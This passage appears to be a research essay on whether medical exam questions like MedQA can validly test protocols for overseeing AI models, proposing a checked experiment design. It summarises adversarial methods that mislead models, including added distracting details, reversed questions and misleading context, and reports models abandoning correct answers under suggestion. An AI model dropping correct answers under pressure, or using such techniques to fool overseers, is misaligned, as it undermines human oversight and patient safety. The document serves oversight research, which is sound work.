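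The exam that American internists take after their specialist training gives a similar result. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed newly trained hospitalists, doctors who work only with hospital inpatients. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which sets the exam, also runs a newer assessment in which practising doctors answer up to 30 questions a quarter and may look things up. ABIM (2025) reports a study of hospitalists who took the newer assessment.

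| Study | Doctors | Hospital stays | Scores compared | Difference in deaths | Fewer deaths per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abulela and colleagues | 1,744 | 150,907 | One standard deviation apart | 6% lower odds, in hospital | About 1.6 |
| Gray and colleagues | 6,898 | 455,120 | Top and bottom quarters | 8% lower, within 7 days | About 2.8 |
| ABIM | Over 4,000 | Over 260,000 | Top and bottom quarters | 8% lower, within 7 days | 4.1 |

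Doctors who can look up facts rely less on memory, so their open-book scores probably reflect how well they find and apply information as well as how much they remember.

None of these studies proves that better medical knowledge saved the patients. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a critique on a medical education blog, points out that a whole team treats each hospital patient, so crediting one doctor with the outcome is doubtful. Training programmes also select doctors partly by USMLE score, so high scorers may get better training and better jobs, which could explain the better outcomes. The same statistical model linked board certification, which doctors earn by passing another exam, to slightly longer hospital stays, a strange result if the model had isolated the effect of knowledge.

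The critique also objects that NBME researchers were evaluating their own organisation's exam with data nobody else has. The result held when the reanalysis used a different statistical method, but the reanalysis relied on the same data and again involved NBME researchers. Gray and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital, so better hospitals can't explain their result, although better training still could. Their lead author works for ABIM, which has a similar interest in the answer.

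The studies compare only doctors who passed the USMLE, because people who never passed it don't treat patients. Abulela and colleagues expect this limitation to make the link look weaker than it is.

Gray and colleagues also examined the ratings that supervisors give doctors at the end of their training. Patients of highly rated doctors did no better than patients of low-rated doctors, and their seven-day death rate was 2.7% higher, with a confidence interval from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. The rating for medical knowledge had no reliable link to outcomes either. Here the exam predicted patients' outcomes better than experts' opinions, which are the usual alternative to an answer key.

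### Why the link may not carry over to models

All the doctors in these studies had finished medical school and treated patients under supervision. A student who learns that lisinopril can cause swelling usually also learns to ask about medicines, look into a patient's throat and call for help. A high score from someone with this training is partly a sign of skills the exam doesn't test. A language model can learn the fact about lisinopril from text without acquiring any of those skills.

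Alaa and colleagues argue more generally that examiners refined exams over decades by observing how people perform, and that there is no compelling reason to assume the scores mean the same thing for models. If each standard deviation in a doctor's exam score lowers patients' odds of death by 6%, three standard deviations would lower them by about 17%. A model's scoring three standard deviations above the average doctor is not, by itself, a reason to expect that benefit from the model.

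Exam scores may predict outcomes because knowledge improves doctors' decisions, in which case part of the benefit might carry over to models. But scores may also predict outcomes because high scorers get better training and jobs, and then we couldn't infer anything about models. The studies of doctors can't separate these explanations. Gray and colleagues also found that doctors in the top quarter requested 2.4% more specialist consultations than those in the bottom quarter. Some of their advantage may have come from knowing when to ask for help, and a model can't ask for help when it answers a MedQA question.

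### The work behind a stem

By the time a candidate reads a stem, the question writer has done much of a doctor's work. With the swollen-lips question, the writer has:

- Gathered the history. Somebody has already found out that the man takes lisinopril, and has checked for itching and hives. He might not have mentioned a blood pressure tablet that he has taken for years.
- Chosen the relevant findings. A real patient might also talk about his bad knee, a new washing powder and the prawns he ate last night, and two of those would point towards allergy.
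- Guaranteed the facts. Candidates can trust everything in the stem, whereas patients misremember their medicines and hospital records contain mistakes.
- Fixed the question. The exam asks which substance is responsible for the swelling. A doctor who meets this man first has to decide whether he is about to stop breathing.

An overseer who judges the model's answer gets the same help. The overseer can check whether the model used the information about lisinopril, but never has to notice that the model failed to ask about medicines. For the man with the weak arm and leg, the stem reports the Babinski sign, so neither the model nor the overseer has to think of testing for it.

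Requiring a single best answer also removes some uncertainty. The script concordance test, another format in medical education, is designed to keep it. Candidates read a short case with a possible diagnosis, then a new piece of information, and rate how much it raises or lowers the likelihood of the diagnosis. The examiners give the same items to a panel of experienced doctors and award credit for each rating according to how many of the doctors chose it.

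Suppose the diagnosis is an allergic reaction and the new information is that the man has no hives. Of ten panel members, six say this makes allergy somewhat less likely, three say much less likely, and one says it changes nothing. Under the usual scoring rule, a candidate who agrees with the six gets full credit, one who agrees with the three gets half, and one who agrees with the last doctor gets a sixth. An overseer who doubted the model slightly too much would lose only part of the credit, whereas with an ordinary answer key, the answer would be either right or wrong. But the score measures agreement with a panel, and the panel members may share a mistake.

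### MedQA next to real clinical notes

Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA's construct validity, meaning how well it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, by comparing it with notes from a large academic medical centre. They took 100 inpatient and 100 outpatient progress notes and kept the section of each in which the doctor assesses the patient and plans what to do. A language model then assigned each note and each MedQA question to one of 15 tasks, such as diagnosis, treatment, side effects or medical ethics.

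MedQA covered a range of the tasks but had disproportionately many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Part of the reason is probably that doctors write progress notes during care, when they often already know the diagnosis. Notes from emergency departments or first visits might look more like MedQA. Each note also got only one label, although a doctor may deal with several problems in the same note. Still, many clinical decisions concern patients whose diagnosis is already known, and a test of an oversight protocol on MedQA would include relatively few of these decisions.

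The team also used a program to count the medical concepts in each text, such as diseases, medicines and symptoms. The real notes contained far more of these concepts than the exam questions did, and many of those in the notes were irrelevant to the decision.

A second experiment tested whether models that answer exam questions correctly also do well with real cases. For each MedQA question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, the researchers found about ten notes in which a doctor's assessment or plan mentioned that answer. They removed the plan and had each model answer the exam question about the real patient. The last column of the table gives each model's estimated score on the notes whose matching question it got wrong. This estimate is (*r* − *mα*) / (1 − *m*), where *m* is the share of MedQA questions the model answered correctly, *r* is its score on all the notes, and *α* is its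 score on the notes whose matching question it got right.

| Model | MedQA | All real notes | Notes, exam question right | Notes, exam question wrong (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
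| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Alaa and colleagues conclude that success on an exam question does little to predict success on similar real cases, because the fourth column is not much higher than the third. But the third column includes the notes in the fourth, which makes the difference look small. The last two columns differ by at least 17 points for five of the seven models, so for those models a right exam answer did help predict success on the matching cases. Some of that gap may come from the answer choices, though. According to the researchers' description of the method, the models chose from the same list both times, so a model that could pick the right option without reading the case would succeed in both.

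Across the seven models, the correlation between MedQA scores and scores on the real notes was close to zero, so the MedQA scores were no help in choosing between models. PMY MedLlama and GPT-4 had the highest exam scores, but Llama 3 did best on the notes. But seven models is a small sample, and GPT-4 often gave no answer to questions about the notes. Its 71% on MedQA is also far below what other researchers reported for it, so the set-up may not have suited it.

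The low scores on the notes are hard to interpret because the matching was crude. A question whose answer is metformin, a diabetes drug, could be matched with the note of a patient who takes metformin but is in hospital with pneumonia. The exam question might then make no sense. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that matching by the correct answer may be a poor measure of clinical similarity. Without doctors' scores on the same pairs, nobody can tell how much of the fall is due to weak models and how much to bad matches.

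### When the model has to ask

Alaa and colleagues describe a test by Johri and colleagues (2025) that replaces the written case with a simulated conversation between a patient and a clinician. The reasoning is that written cases don't test history-taking or open-ended questions, which real diagnosis relies on.

Small gaps in questioning can add up. Suppose a model needs three facts to recognise the cause of the swollen lips: the lisinopril, the absence of itching and the absence of hives. If each fact comes up in 80% of conversations, independently of the others, all three come up in only 51%. A model that always gives the right answer when it has all three facts would have to guess in about half of the conversations, despite a perfect exam score.

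An overseer judging an exam answer checks whether it fits the case, but one judging a conversation must also check whether the model collected enough information. Someone who has never heard of swelling caused by lisinopril has no reason to notice that the model didn't ask about it. When patients use a model on their own, they are both the overseer and the only source of facts. The laypeople in Recchia and colleagues' experiments judged questions that already contained the facts of the case, so the results don't include failures to notice that a model collected too little information.

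### Adding details that should not matter

An easier way to make exam questions more like real cases is to alter them. *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) adapts a software testing method in which engineers feed a program unexpected input to find where it breaks. It used GPT-4 to add patient details, such as income, origin or habits, to MedQA questions in order to mislead another model. GPT-4 knew the correct answer and was told that its additions must not change it. After each failed attempt, it read the other model's reasoning and tried again, up to five times.

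In one example question, a six-year-old boy has jaundice, anaemia and severe bone pain, and some of his blood cells are curved. The answer key gives sickle cell disease. GPT-4 added to the question that the family was poor and trusted herbal remedies, that the parents came from a region where haemoglobin C, another inherited blood condition, was common, and that a sibling had a third inherited blood condition. The other model then changed its answer from sickle cell disease to haemoglobin C.

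Some of these details are relevant, because the parents' origin and the sibling's illness make other inherited blood conditions more likely. The question also refers to a picture of a blood test that would help tell the conditions apart, but the text doesn't include it. So the alteration may have made the question harder as well as more distracting. To test the examples that their physicians had selected, Ness and colleagues replaced the added details with harmless ones of the same length. The misleading version was clearly more damaging than the 30 harmless versions only in this example.

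These models date from 2024 or earlier. After five attempts, the best of them, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still scored close to the reported human average of 76.6%. When the GPT models changed their answers, most of their explanations left out at least one of the added details, and 10% to 20% mentioned none.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, reported a far more dramatic failure. They tested 16 models on MedQA and took 100 questions that each had answered correctly. An attacking program then had up to five rounds to make the model fail, and could choose or combine six kinds of change:

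- replacing the correct option with a statement that none is correct;
- reversing the question, for example by asking which treatments are not the best;
- raising the number of wrong options from four to eight;
- adding irrelevant sentences to the story;
- adding a misleading cue, such as a senior colleague's opinion;
- giving a test result or vital sign an impossible value.

The median model failed on 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest failure rate, at 69%. Pan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that high MedQA scores may reflect superficial memorisation.

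The 94% comes from a search for failures, so it is a poor guide to how often a model would fail in ordinary use. If each attempt to make the model fail had an independent 43% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 94% of the time. Patients don't keep adjusting their story in response to a model's answers until it makes a mistake. A failure rate for one randomly chosen change would be much easier to relate to practice.

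The changes also differ in how much they resemble clinical work. Patients tell long stories, colleagues voice hunches, and staff mistype test results. Reversing the question, which was the most damaging change with an average failure rate of 60%, only partly resembles clinical work. Doctors need to know which treatments to avoid, but the models also had to work out how many options to select, a difficulty that comes from the exam format.

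Pan and colleagues also applied the three more realistic changes to 192 open-ended health cases, scoring the answers against physicians' criteria. The six best models failed 76% of the tests on average, again after a search. This makes it less likely that the multiple-choice format alone explains the weakness.

### Questioning an answer afterwards

In many oversight protocols, the overseer can question the model after it has answered. Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, measured what such questioning does to a model's accuracy. They had five models answer all 1,273 MedQA test questions, then sent one further message and recorded the new answer. The message could be:

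- a neutral request to reconsider, such as a request to check the reasoning again;
- a suggestion of a wrong answer, which the message attributed to someone else, such as a senior clinician;
- a paragraph of background information that favoured a wrong answer, written by GPT-4.1.

The instructions for two versions of the background paragraph required medically accurate text that did not contradict the right answer. The versions differed mainly in whether the message presented the text as plausible evidence or as a result from a medical knowledge base. The table gives the average for the neutral requests and the wrong suggestions, and the figure for the supposed search result.

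| Model | First answer | After a neutral request | After a wrong suggestion | After a misleading search result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.0% | 89.5% | 47.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 84.6% | 48.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 89.9% | 87.0% | 32.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7% | 84.4% | 69.1% | 27.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2% | 64.1% | 54.2% | 24.4% |

Neutral requests that an overseer might sensibly make lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, although Manczak and colleagues treat these requests as a control and say they had little or no effect. Their description is true of four other models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 69.6% when a message asked it to look for unsupported assumptions, even though nothing in the message pointed to a wrong answer. Asking it to double-check lowered its accuracy to 81.5%.

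The effect of a wrong suggestion depends heavily on its wording and timing. In Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, hints that flatly stated a wrong option was correct misled all three models most of the time. When Manczak and colleagues presented the suggestion as another person's belief, GPT-4.1 mostly ignored it. Claude Sonnet 4 also resisted such suggestions when they came with the original question, averaging 89.3% accuracy, but its accuracy fell by almost half when they came after its answer.

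The misleading paragraphs lowered accuracy the most. Like the argument that fooled the lay overseer in the swollen-lips case, they mislead by using true statements. Every model was affected more on Step 2 and 3 questions, which concern patient care, than on Step 1 questions about basic science.

Doctors get true but unhelpful information from colleagues, patients and search engines, so this test is closer to practice than a reversed question. But GPT-4.1 wrote the paragraphs to support the most tempting wrong answer, whereas a real search would sometimes return a page that supports the right one. A model may also reasonably treat an added paragraph as a sign that the user thinks it matters.

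These results affect how experimenters should score consultancy and other protocols in which the overseer questions the model. The deference baseline depends on the model having one answer for the overseer to accept. If the model changes its answer during the conversation, there are two baselines, one for its first answer and one for its last. An overseer who questions Claude Sonnet 4 and then accepts its final answer could score well below one who accepts its first answer without questioning it. A change of answer can also help the overseer, as it did in some of the chats in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. Recording both answers would help experimenters tell whether the overseer judged the model well or persuaded it to change its answer.

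### What counts in the exam's favour

Nobody can recognise swelling as a side effect of lisinopril without knowing that the drug can cause it. A model that fails the exam question is therefore likely to miss the same problem in a patient, though a model that passes may miss it too. The studies of doctors are consistent with such knowledge preventing some deaths. The estimates from Alaa and colleagues' data also suggest that, for most of the models, failing an exam question was associated with failing on matching real notes.

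People are also easy to mislead, including the doctors who judged GPT-4's answers in Adversarial MedQA. Pan et al. and Manczak et al. measured how far models' scores fell from their initial level, but not whether doctors would have resisted the same pressure. Some of the weaknesses they found may be common to anyone who reads a persuasive text.

Newer models may also have narrowed the gaps. Alaa and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama 3, and the named models in the later tests of altered questions date from 2025 or earlier. Resistance already varied widely among those later models. GPT-4.1 lost three points after a wrong suggestion and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 43, although their scores on the ordinary questions differed by little more than one point. o4-mini withstood Pan and colleagues' attacks about a third of the time, while most models almost never did. Because of this variation, it is risky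 to apply any of these failure rates to today's models or to assume that the problems have gone away. A rising MedQA score would not show whether they have.

### What a protocol tested on exam questions can claim

A result on exam questions supports claims about supervision in which the supervisor has a complete and accurate written case, one fixed question and a short list of possible answers. If laypeople using a new protocol reject 70% of a model's wrong MedQA answers and accept 90% of its right ones, the researchers can say that the protocol helps laypeople judge a proposed answer under these conditions. Some clinical work is close to these conditions, such as checking a model's reading of a referral letter that another doctor has written carefully.

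If overseers catch 70% of a model's mistakes on exam questions, that rate can't be applied to other work without knowing what kinds of mistakes the model makes there. Suppose the overseers catch 70% of mistakes that conflict with facts in front of them, but only 20% of those that arise because nobody asked for a necessary fact. If half of the model's mistakes in a clinic are of the second kind, the overseers will catch 45% overall. If nine in ten are, they will catch 25%. An experiment with ordinary exam questions measures the first rate, but not the second rate or how common each kind of mistake is in a clinic.

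Comparisons between protocols may carry over to the clinic better than the rates themselves. If critique beats open consultancy on MedQA because it draws attention to facts that the answer ignores, it should have the same advantage wherever those facts are available. But an exam question includes all the needed facts, while in a clinic some are missing. Being able to ask questions, as open consultancy allows, could matter much more there, and open consultancy could then beat critique.

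An oversight protocol that fails on exam questions may also fail in the clinic, because laypeople who can't spot a mistake in a complete case will probably not spot it in an incomplete one. There are exceptions, because doctors in the clinic can gather information beyond the written case. A doctor who can't tell from the written case whether the model is right about a patient's swollen lips can examine the patient, stop his lisinopril, ask a colleague, or watch what happens over the next few hours.

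## Better sources of truth and how to use exam questions safely

Researchers who want a better source of truth than a MedQA answer key can use newer medical tests, or keep the exam questions and check them before use. Several of the newer tests more closely resemble a doctor's work, but their answers depend more on the opinions of particular experts.

### Harder questions with the same kind of key

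The smallest change is to use harder exam questions, such as those in MedXpertQA (Zuo and colleagues), which has 2,455 text questions and 2,005 questions with images. Each question still has one correct option, so scoring stays simple.

Making the questions hard was wasteful, since only 12% of the original 37,543 survived. Removing those that were too easy for people left 10,146, and removing those that were too easy for language models left 4,737.

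For the first filter, Zuo and colleagues used past candidates' answers to calculate a Brier score for each question:

*B* = (1/*N*) × Σ(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)²,

where *N* is the number of options, *yᵢ* is 1 for the keyed option and 0 for the others, and *ŷᵢ* is the share of people who chose option *i*. A high score means that people mostly missed the keyed answer. In NBME's example of a wrong key, 2% of candidates chose the keyed option and 76% chose another. If the question has five options and the remaining 22% of candidates are spread evenly, *B* is about 0.31. With the key corrected, it falls to about 0.015. So a wrong key can make an easy question look very hard, and a filter for difficulty will tend to keep it.

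Two language models then reworded the remaining questions to make them harder to recognise, and added wrong answers until each text question had ten options. Doctors who reviewed the results found options that didn't fit the question in 399 of the roughly 2,600 text questions, and inconsistent information in 73. They corrected most of these faults, but rewriting questions to prevent memorisation needs medical supervision.

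Medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams averaged 42.6% on the original text questions, which had fewer answer options. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 44.7% on a sample of about 245 questions. Newer models probably do better, so an experimenter would have to measure the gap again. Rechecking the answer keys would also require specialists from many fields.

### Marking the faulty step

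Another approach keeps the exam questions but tests the reasoning instead of the answer. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes questions from seven datasets, including MedQA and MedMCQA, and pairs a correct chain of reasoning for each question with a corrupted one. The evaluation set has 6,500 questions, 13,000 chains and 113,910 labelled steps, and another 6,870 questions are for training.

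Language models inserted the errors, which come in 14 types, such as removing a safety check, inventing a test result or reversing cause and effect. In one corrupted chain, the model invents a blood test result and uses it in later steps, yet still reaches the right diagnosis. If only the final answer were graded, as on an exam question, an overseer who accepted it would get full marks. With these chains, the experimenter can also ask the overseer which step is wrong.

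The researchers know which steps they changed, so they partly know the truth in advance. They then had 86 physicians from major Chinese hospitals review the chains. On a blinded sample, pairs of physicians agreed on 84.7% of the steps, and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.69. However, Zheng and colleagues adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. They dropped 1,600 candidate questions whose corrections failed this vote, which may have removed some where the physicians were right and the models were wrong.

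Zheng and colleagues tested models rather than people as judges. Their main score averages two F1 scores, one for finding faulty steps and one for recognising correct ones. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4%, the highest of the 20 models that received only instructions. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 86.6% after training on the other part of the dataset.

The models behaved very differently, which these averages don't show. GPT-5.4 caught 79% of the faulty steps in corrupted chains and accepted 74% of the correct ones. An average corrupted chain has 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are faulty, so GPT-5.4 would flag about four steps, one or two of them wrongly. QwQ-32B caught 86% of the faulty steps but accepted only 16% of the correct ones. The trained model raised a false alarm on just 2% of fully correct chains, but it caught only 53% of the steps affected by a missing prerequisite and 69% of those affected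 by a missing safety check. Overseers may have similar trouble noticing what a chain leaves out.

MedPRMBench gives an oversight experiment far more errors than a strong model makes on MedQA, without taking more of doctors' time. But its errors are artificial and may be easier to catch than natural ones, as assigned wrong answers were in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a set of natural errors that physicians have marked.

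### Real questions scored against a list

Patients don't give multiple-choice options when they ask for advice. To score free-text answers, some researchers use a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should include or avoid. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) write in *LiveMedBench* that HealthBench, a 2025 test by Arora and colleagues, was the first to use a separate rubric for each case. HealthBench relied on extensive work by human annotators, and Yan and colleagues built a successor that automates most of this work.

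LiveMedBench has 2,756 cases from four online medical communities, 1,568 in English and 1,188 in Chinese, with weekly updates. Each case includes a verified physician's reply. Language models extract the patient's story and the physician's advice, check the advice against medical literature and guidelines, and turn it into criteria, an average of six per case. Another model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, including negative weights for harmful advice, divided by the highest possible total. Negative scores count as zero.

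An invented rubric for the man with swollen lips might give 10 points for telling him to stop lisinopril, 8 for sending him to emergency care and 6 for naming the drug as the likely cause. It might subtract 10 for telling him to keep taking it. An answer that names the drug and sends him to emergency care, but doesn't tell him to stop taking it, scores 14 out of 24, or 58%. The rubric doesn't set a threshold for accepting an answer, so the experimenter has to set a pass mark or ask the overseer to find what is missing. The second option seems better, because the omission could hurt the patient.

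GPT-5.2 had the best score in early 2026, at 39.2%. On HealthBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52% and GPT-4.1 scored 48%. On a harder subset, they scored 19% and 16%, close to their LiveMedBench results. Yan and colleagues report that even the best models often fail to ask for missing information before giving advice, a weakness that ordinary exam questions can't reveal.

Only cases posted after a model's training ended can be free of contamination, although Yan and colleagues call the test contamination-free. On those cases, 32 of the 38 models scored lower than on the full set, by at most four points. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to contamination and outdated knowledge, but the newer cases may also have been harder.

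The bigger worry for oversight is that a rubric built from one physician's reply will penalise a model for sound advice the physician didn't think of. Two physicians checked 50 cases and accepted 96% and 91% of the criteria. The grader's scores for whole answers correlated at only 0.54 with the physicians' scores, although that was twice the figure for a model that gave an overall mark without a rubric. If a new protocol improved overseers' results by a few points on this test, grading errors could easily explain the gain.

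### Simulated patients and reviewing physicians

Simulated consultations include the questioning that exam stems leave out. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. They played each scenario once with g-AMIE and once with each of two groups of clinicians. g-AMIE is a Google system that gathers a patient's history but must not give individual medical advice, and the clinicians worked under the same restriction. The overseeing physicians then reviewed a case note and a draft message to the patient.

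The scenario still has a partial answer key, because its writers know which disease the patient is supposed to have and recorded the recommended next steps and ten warning signs to ask about. A separate group of 19 physicians rated everything else, including the quality of the notes and the overseer's decision.

g-AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs on average, more than either group of clinicians. Its leading diagnosis matched the scenario's in 82% of cases. The overseers sent its message, sometimes after editing it, in 93% of cases, and reviewing a case took about 40% less of a physician's time than holding a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

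According to the raters, the overseers' edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. This resembles the finding that people can worsen the output of a model that outperforms them, but the raters may have disagreed with the overseers about what a good note needs. Some overseers edited for brevity or billing, for example. The raters considered the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, so either the supervision was poor or the two groups of experienced physicians had different standards.

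This is the closest of these tests to actual supervision, although every patient was invented, so no one's health depended on the decisions. It is also the most expensive. It took actors, 40 clinicians for the comparison groups, 20 overseers and 19 raters to produce 60 scenarios. The system's leading diagnosis was wrong in about 11 of them, too few to estimate how often an overseer would catch such a mistake.

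### What happens when experts supply the key

| Test | Where the truth comes from | What an overseer can be scored on | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 1,273 test questions | Key from a preparation website | Verdict | Few mistakes by strong models, and some wrong keys |
| MedXpertQA, 4,460 questions | Exam key that doctors reviewed | Verdict | Selection for difficulty favours wrong keys |
| MedPRMBench, 6,500 questions | Inserted errors that doctors reviewed | Finding the faulty step | Artificial errors |
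| LiveMedBench, 2,756 cases | One physician's reply, turned into a rubric | Finding omissions and harmful advice | Errors in the rubric or grading |
| g-AMIE study, 60 scenarios | Scenario plus physicians' ratings | Edits and the decision to send | Disagreement between physicians, and few cases |

As questions get closer to medical practice, expert opinion gradually replaces the single answer key, because practical questions have more than one acceptable answer. Two doctors can agree that lisinopril caused the swelling and still disagree about how long to watch the patient. Using expert opinion addresses the problem that a key covers too little of a doctor's work, but it makes the standard depend on who set it.

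Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured how much that can matter. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, and had medical professionals, students and AI researchers mark errors section by section. GPT-5 also searched the answers for errors. Where the annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, adjudicators decided whether there was an error. Some were medical experts, and others were fact-checkers who had to find published evidence.

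A single annotator caught only about 21% of the errors in the reference based on the medical experts' decisions, and 20% in the one based on the fact-checkers' decisions. GPT-5 caught 71% and 80%, respectively. Some of the errors the annotators missed were major, since the experts initially judged that there was a major error in 35% of cases.

The 20% figure probably understates how well the annotators did. The adjudicators sometimes counted missing information or a bad citation as an error, although the annotators' instructions excluded these. They also read the annotators' and GPT-5's comments before their final decision, and a persuasive comment could have swayed them. On the other hand, errors that nobody noticed are not in the reference.

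The adjudicators also disagreed with each other. Two medical experts gave different verdicts on 19% of the sections they both judged, and two fact-checkers did so on 33%. Most of these sections were disputed, so disagreement on a random sample would probably be lower.

The choice of reference labels greatly changed how accurate GPT-5 appeared. When Cecil and Freedman used only sections on which all the first annotators agreed, only six sections counted as errors and 2% of GPT-5's flags counted as correct, compared with 90% under adjudicated labels. An oversight experiment could make the same mistake and count a careful overseer's correct flags as false alarms because the first expert had missed the errors.

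None of these tests is better than a checked exam key for every purpose. Exam questions are still the cheapest way to compare two protocols on many mistakes, and MedPRMBench can add a test of error finding. Rubrics and simulated consultations are more useful for finding out whether a protocol that worked on exam questions fails when information is missing.

### A design for MedQA questions

The following design would use MedQA's test questions to find out whether a critique helps people without medical training more than open consultancy does. It guards against the main defects.

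1. Choose a model that makes enough mistakes, and measure the gap. Ministral 8B answered 77.4% of the test questions correctly in 2026, so it got 985 right and 288 wrong. Volunteers like the planned overseers should answer a sample of questions alone first. If they score close to 77%, the experiment needs different people or a stronger model.
2. Take all 288 wrong answers and a random 400 of the right ones. The experiment won't need all 985 right answers, and checking them would waste clinicians' time.
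3. Have two clinicians who know American practice judge each question without seeing the key or the model's answer. They can consult references, choose an option or say that nobody can answer the question as written. If neither chooses the keyed option, drop the question. If only one does, a third clinician compares the two answers without knowing which is keyed, and the question stays only if the keyed one wins.
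4. Remove questions that the overseers can look up or already know. Search for the text of each question online, and have a separate group of similar people try to answer it with the same internet access that the overseers will have. Drop those that most of them get right. If the overseer is a model, have it answer each question several times alone and drop those it reliably gets right, whether from memory or from knowledge.
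5. Balance the right and wrong answers. Match each wrong answer with a right one on a question of similar length, subject and difficulty for other models. Otherwise, overseers could do well by rejecting answers to difficult-looking questions.
6. Assign overseers at random to critique, open consultancy or the model's answer alone. Each person sees a question only once, but every question appears in all three groups. In consultancy, record the model's first and last answers, since it may change its mind.
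7. Score the explanation as well as the verdict. Before the experiment, two clinicians independently list the flaws in each wrong answer. If an overseer names a flaw that is not on the list, an adjudicator decides whether it is real, first without and then with the clinicians' comments.
8. Repeat about 80 questions without choices. The model writes a new answer to each, clinicians decide whether it is acceptable, and new overseers judge it.
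9. Report the share of right answers accepted, the share of wrong answers rejected and the share of flaws found, next to the deference baseline.

The third step takes the most time. Two clinicians checking 688 questions would need about 90 hours in total at the four minutes per question that the Med-Gemini physicians spent, or about 670 hours at the 29 minutes in *FindTheFlaws*. In their audit of MedCalc-Bench, Ye and colleagues saved time by sending physicians only some of the largest disagreements. That worked well for finding bad labels, which had made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were. But an oversight experiment needs the same check on questions where the model and the key agree as on those where they disagree, because checking only the disagreements would leave errors among the supposedly right answers.

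### How many questions survive

The counts below are illustrative, except for the initial 288 wrong answers. The last column gives the smallest difference between two groups' detection rates that would be statistically significant if each group judged every wrong answer once and caught about half of them.

| Stage (illustrative counts) | Wrong answers left | Right answers left | Difference needed |
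|---|---|---|---|
| Starting sample | 288 | 400 | 8 points |
| Clinicians support the key | 216 | 352 | 9 points |
| Overseers don't know and can't find the answer | 170 | 250 | 11 points |
| Right and wrong answers balanced | 170 | 170 | 11 points |
| Clinicians agree on the main flaw | 130 | Not needed | 12 points |

The losses could be larger. In Adversarial MedQA, neither doctor supported the key on 30% of the questions, although those questions were unusually hard.

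A difference that would just reach significance is also too small to plan for, because an experiment would miss a real difference of that size about half the time. With 170 wrong answers, one protocol would have to catch about 15 percentage points more mistakes than the other for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the original 288, 12 points would have been enough. The checks therefore reduce statistical power somewhat, but by less than wrong answer keys could by obscuring a real improvement.

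A stronger model would make the problem much worse. The best model on MedQA in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests made 68 mistakes. At the same rate of loss, 40 would remain, and two protocols would have to differ by 22 points for the difference to be significant. The loss would probably be greater, because more of a strong model's apparent mistakes are errors in the answer key. Using more overseers per question would reduce the noise from individual people, but not the risk that these 40 mistakes are untypical.

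The sample without answer choices has the same limitation. If it contained 40 wrong answers, only a fall of about 17 percentage points or more in the detection rate would be noticeable. The sample can show that a protocol depends heavily on the answer choices, but it can't measure a modest effect.

Balancing also changes what the overall score means. Suppose that overseers with a critique accept 85% of the right answers and reject 55% of the wrong ones. On the balanced set they score 70%, which is 20 points above the deference baseline of 50%. But among all the MedQA questions that would survive the checks, the model would be right about 78.4% of the time. In that mix, the overseers would score

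0.784 × 85% + 0.216 × 55% = 78.5%,

almost exactly the same as someone who accepted every answer. Both comparisons belong in the results. The balanced set gives a better measurement of the overseers' ability to tell right from wrong, and the second calculation shows whether that ability would improve accuracy with this model.

### Defects that remain

The calculation corrects for the artificial number of wrong answers, but not for how that number affects the overseers. Overseers who find mistakes in half the answers may become more suspicious than they would be with a model that is usually right. Giving all the groups the same information about the model keeps the comparison fair, though the rates may still not apply outside the experiment.

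The design also can't show whether the supervised model has memorised a question, because removing what the overseers know or can find doesn't change what the model saw in training.

Checking the answer keys also introduces bias. The experiment keeps only questions on which clinicians agreed, so it contains few of the disputes that make supervision hard. Hiding the key from clinicians stops them from copying its mistakes, but they may still make the same mistakes independently.

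Finally, the mistakes come from a fairly weak model that is trying to answer correctly. Repeating the experiment with GPT-OSS 20B would show whether detection falls as the model improves, but it would reveal little about deliberate deception. No selection of MedQA questions can test whether an overseer notices that the model never asked which medicines the patient takes.
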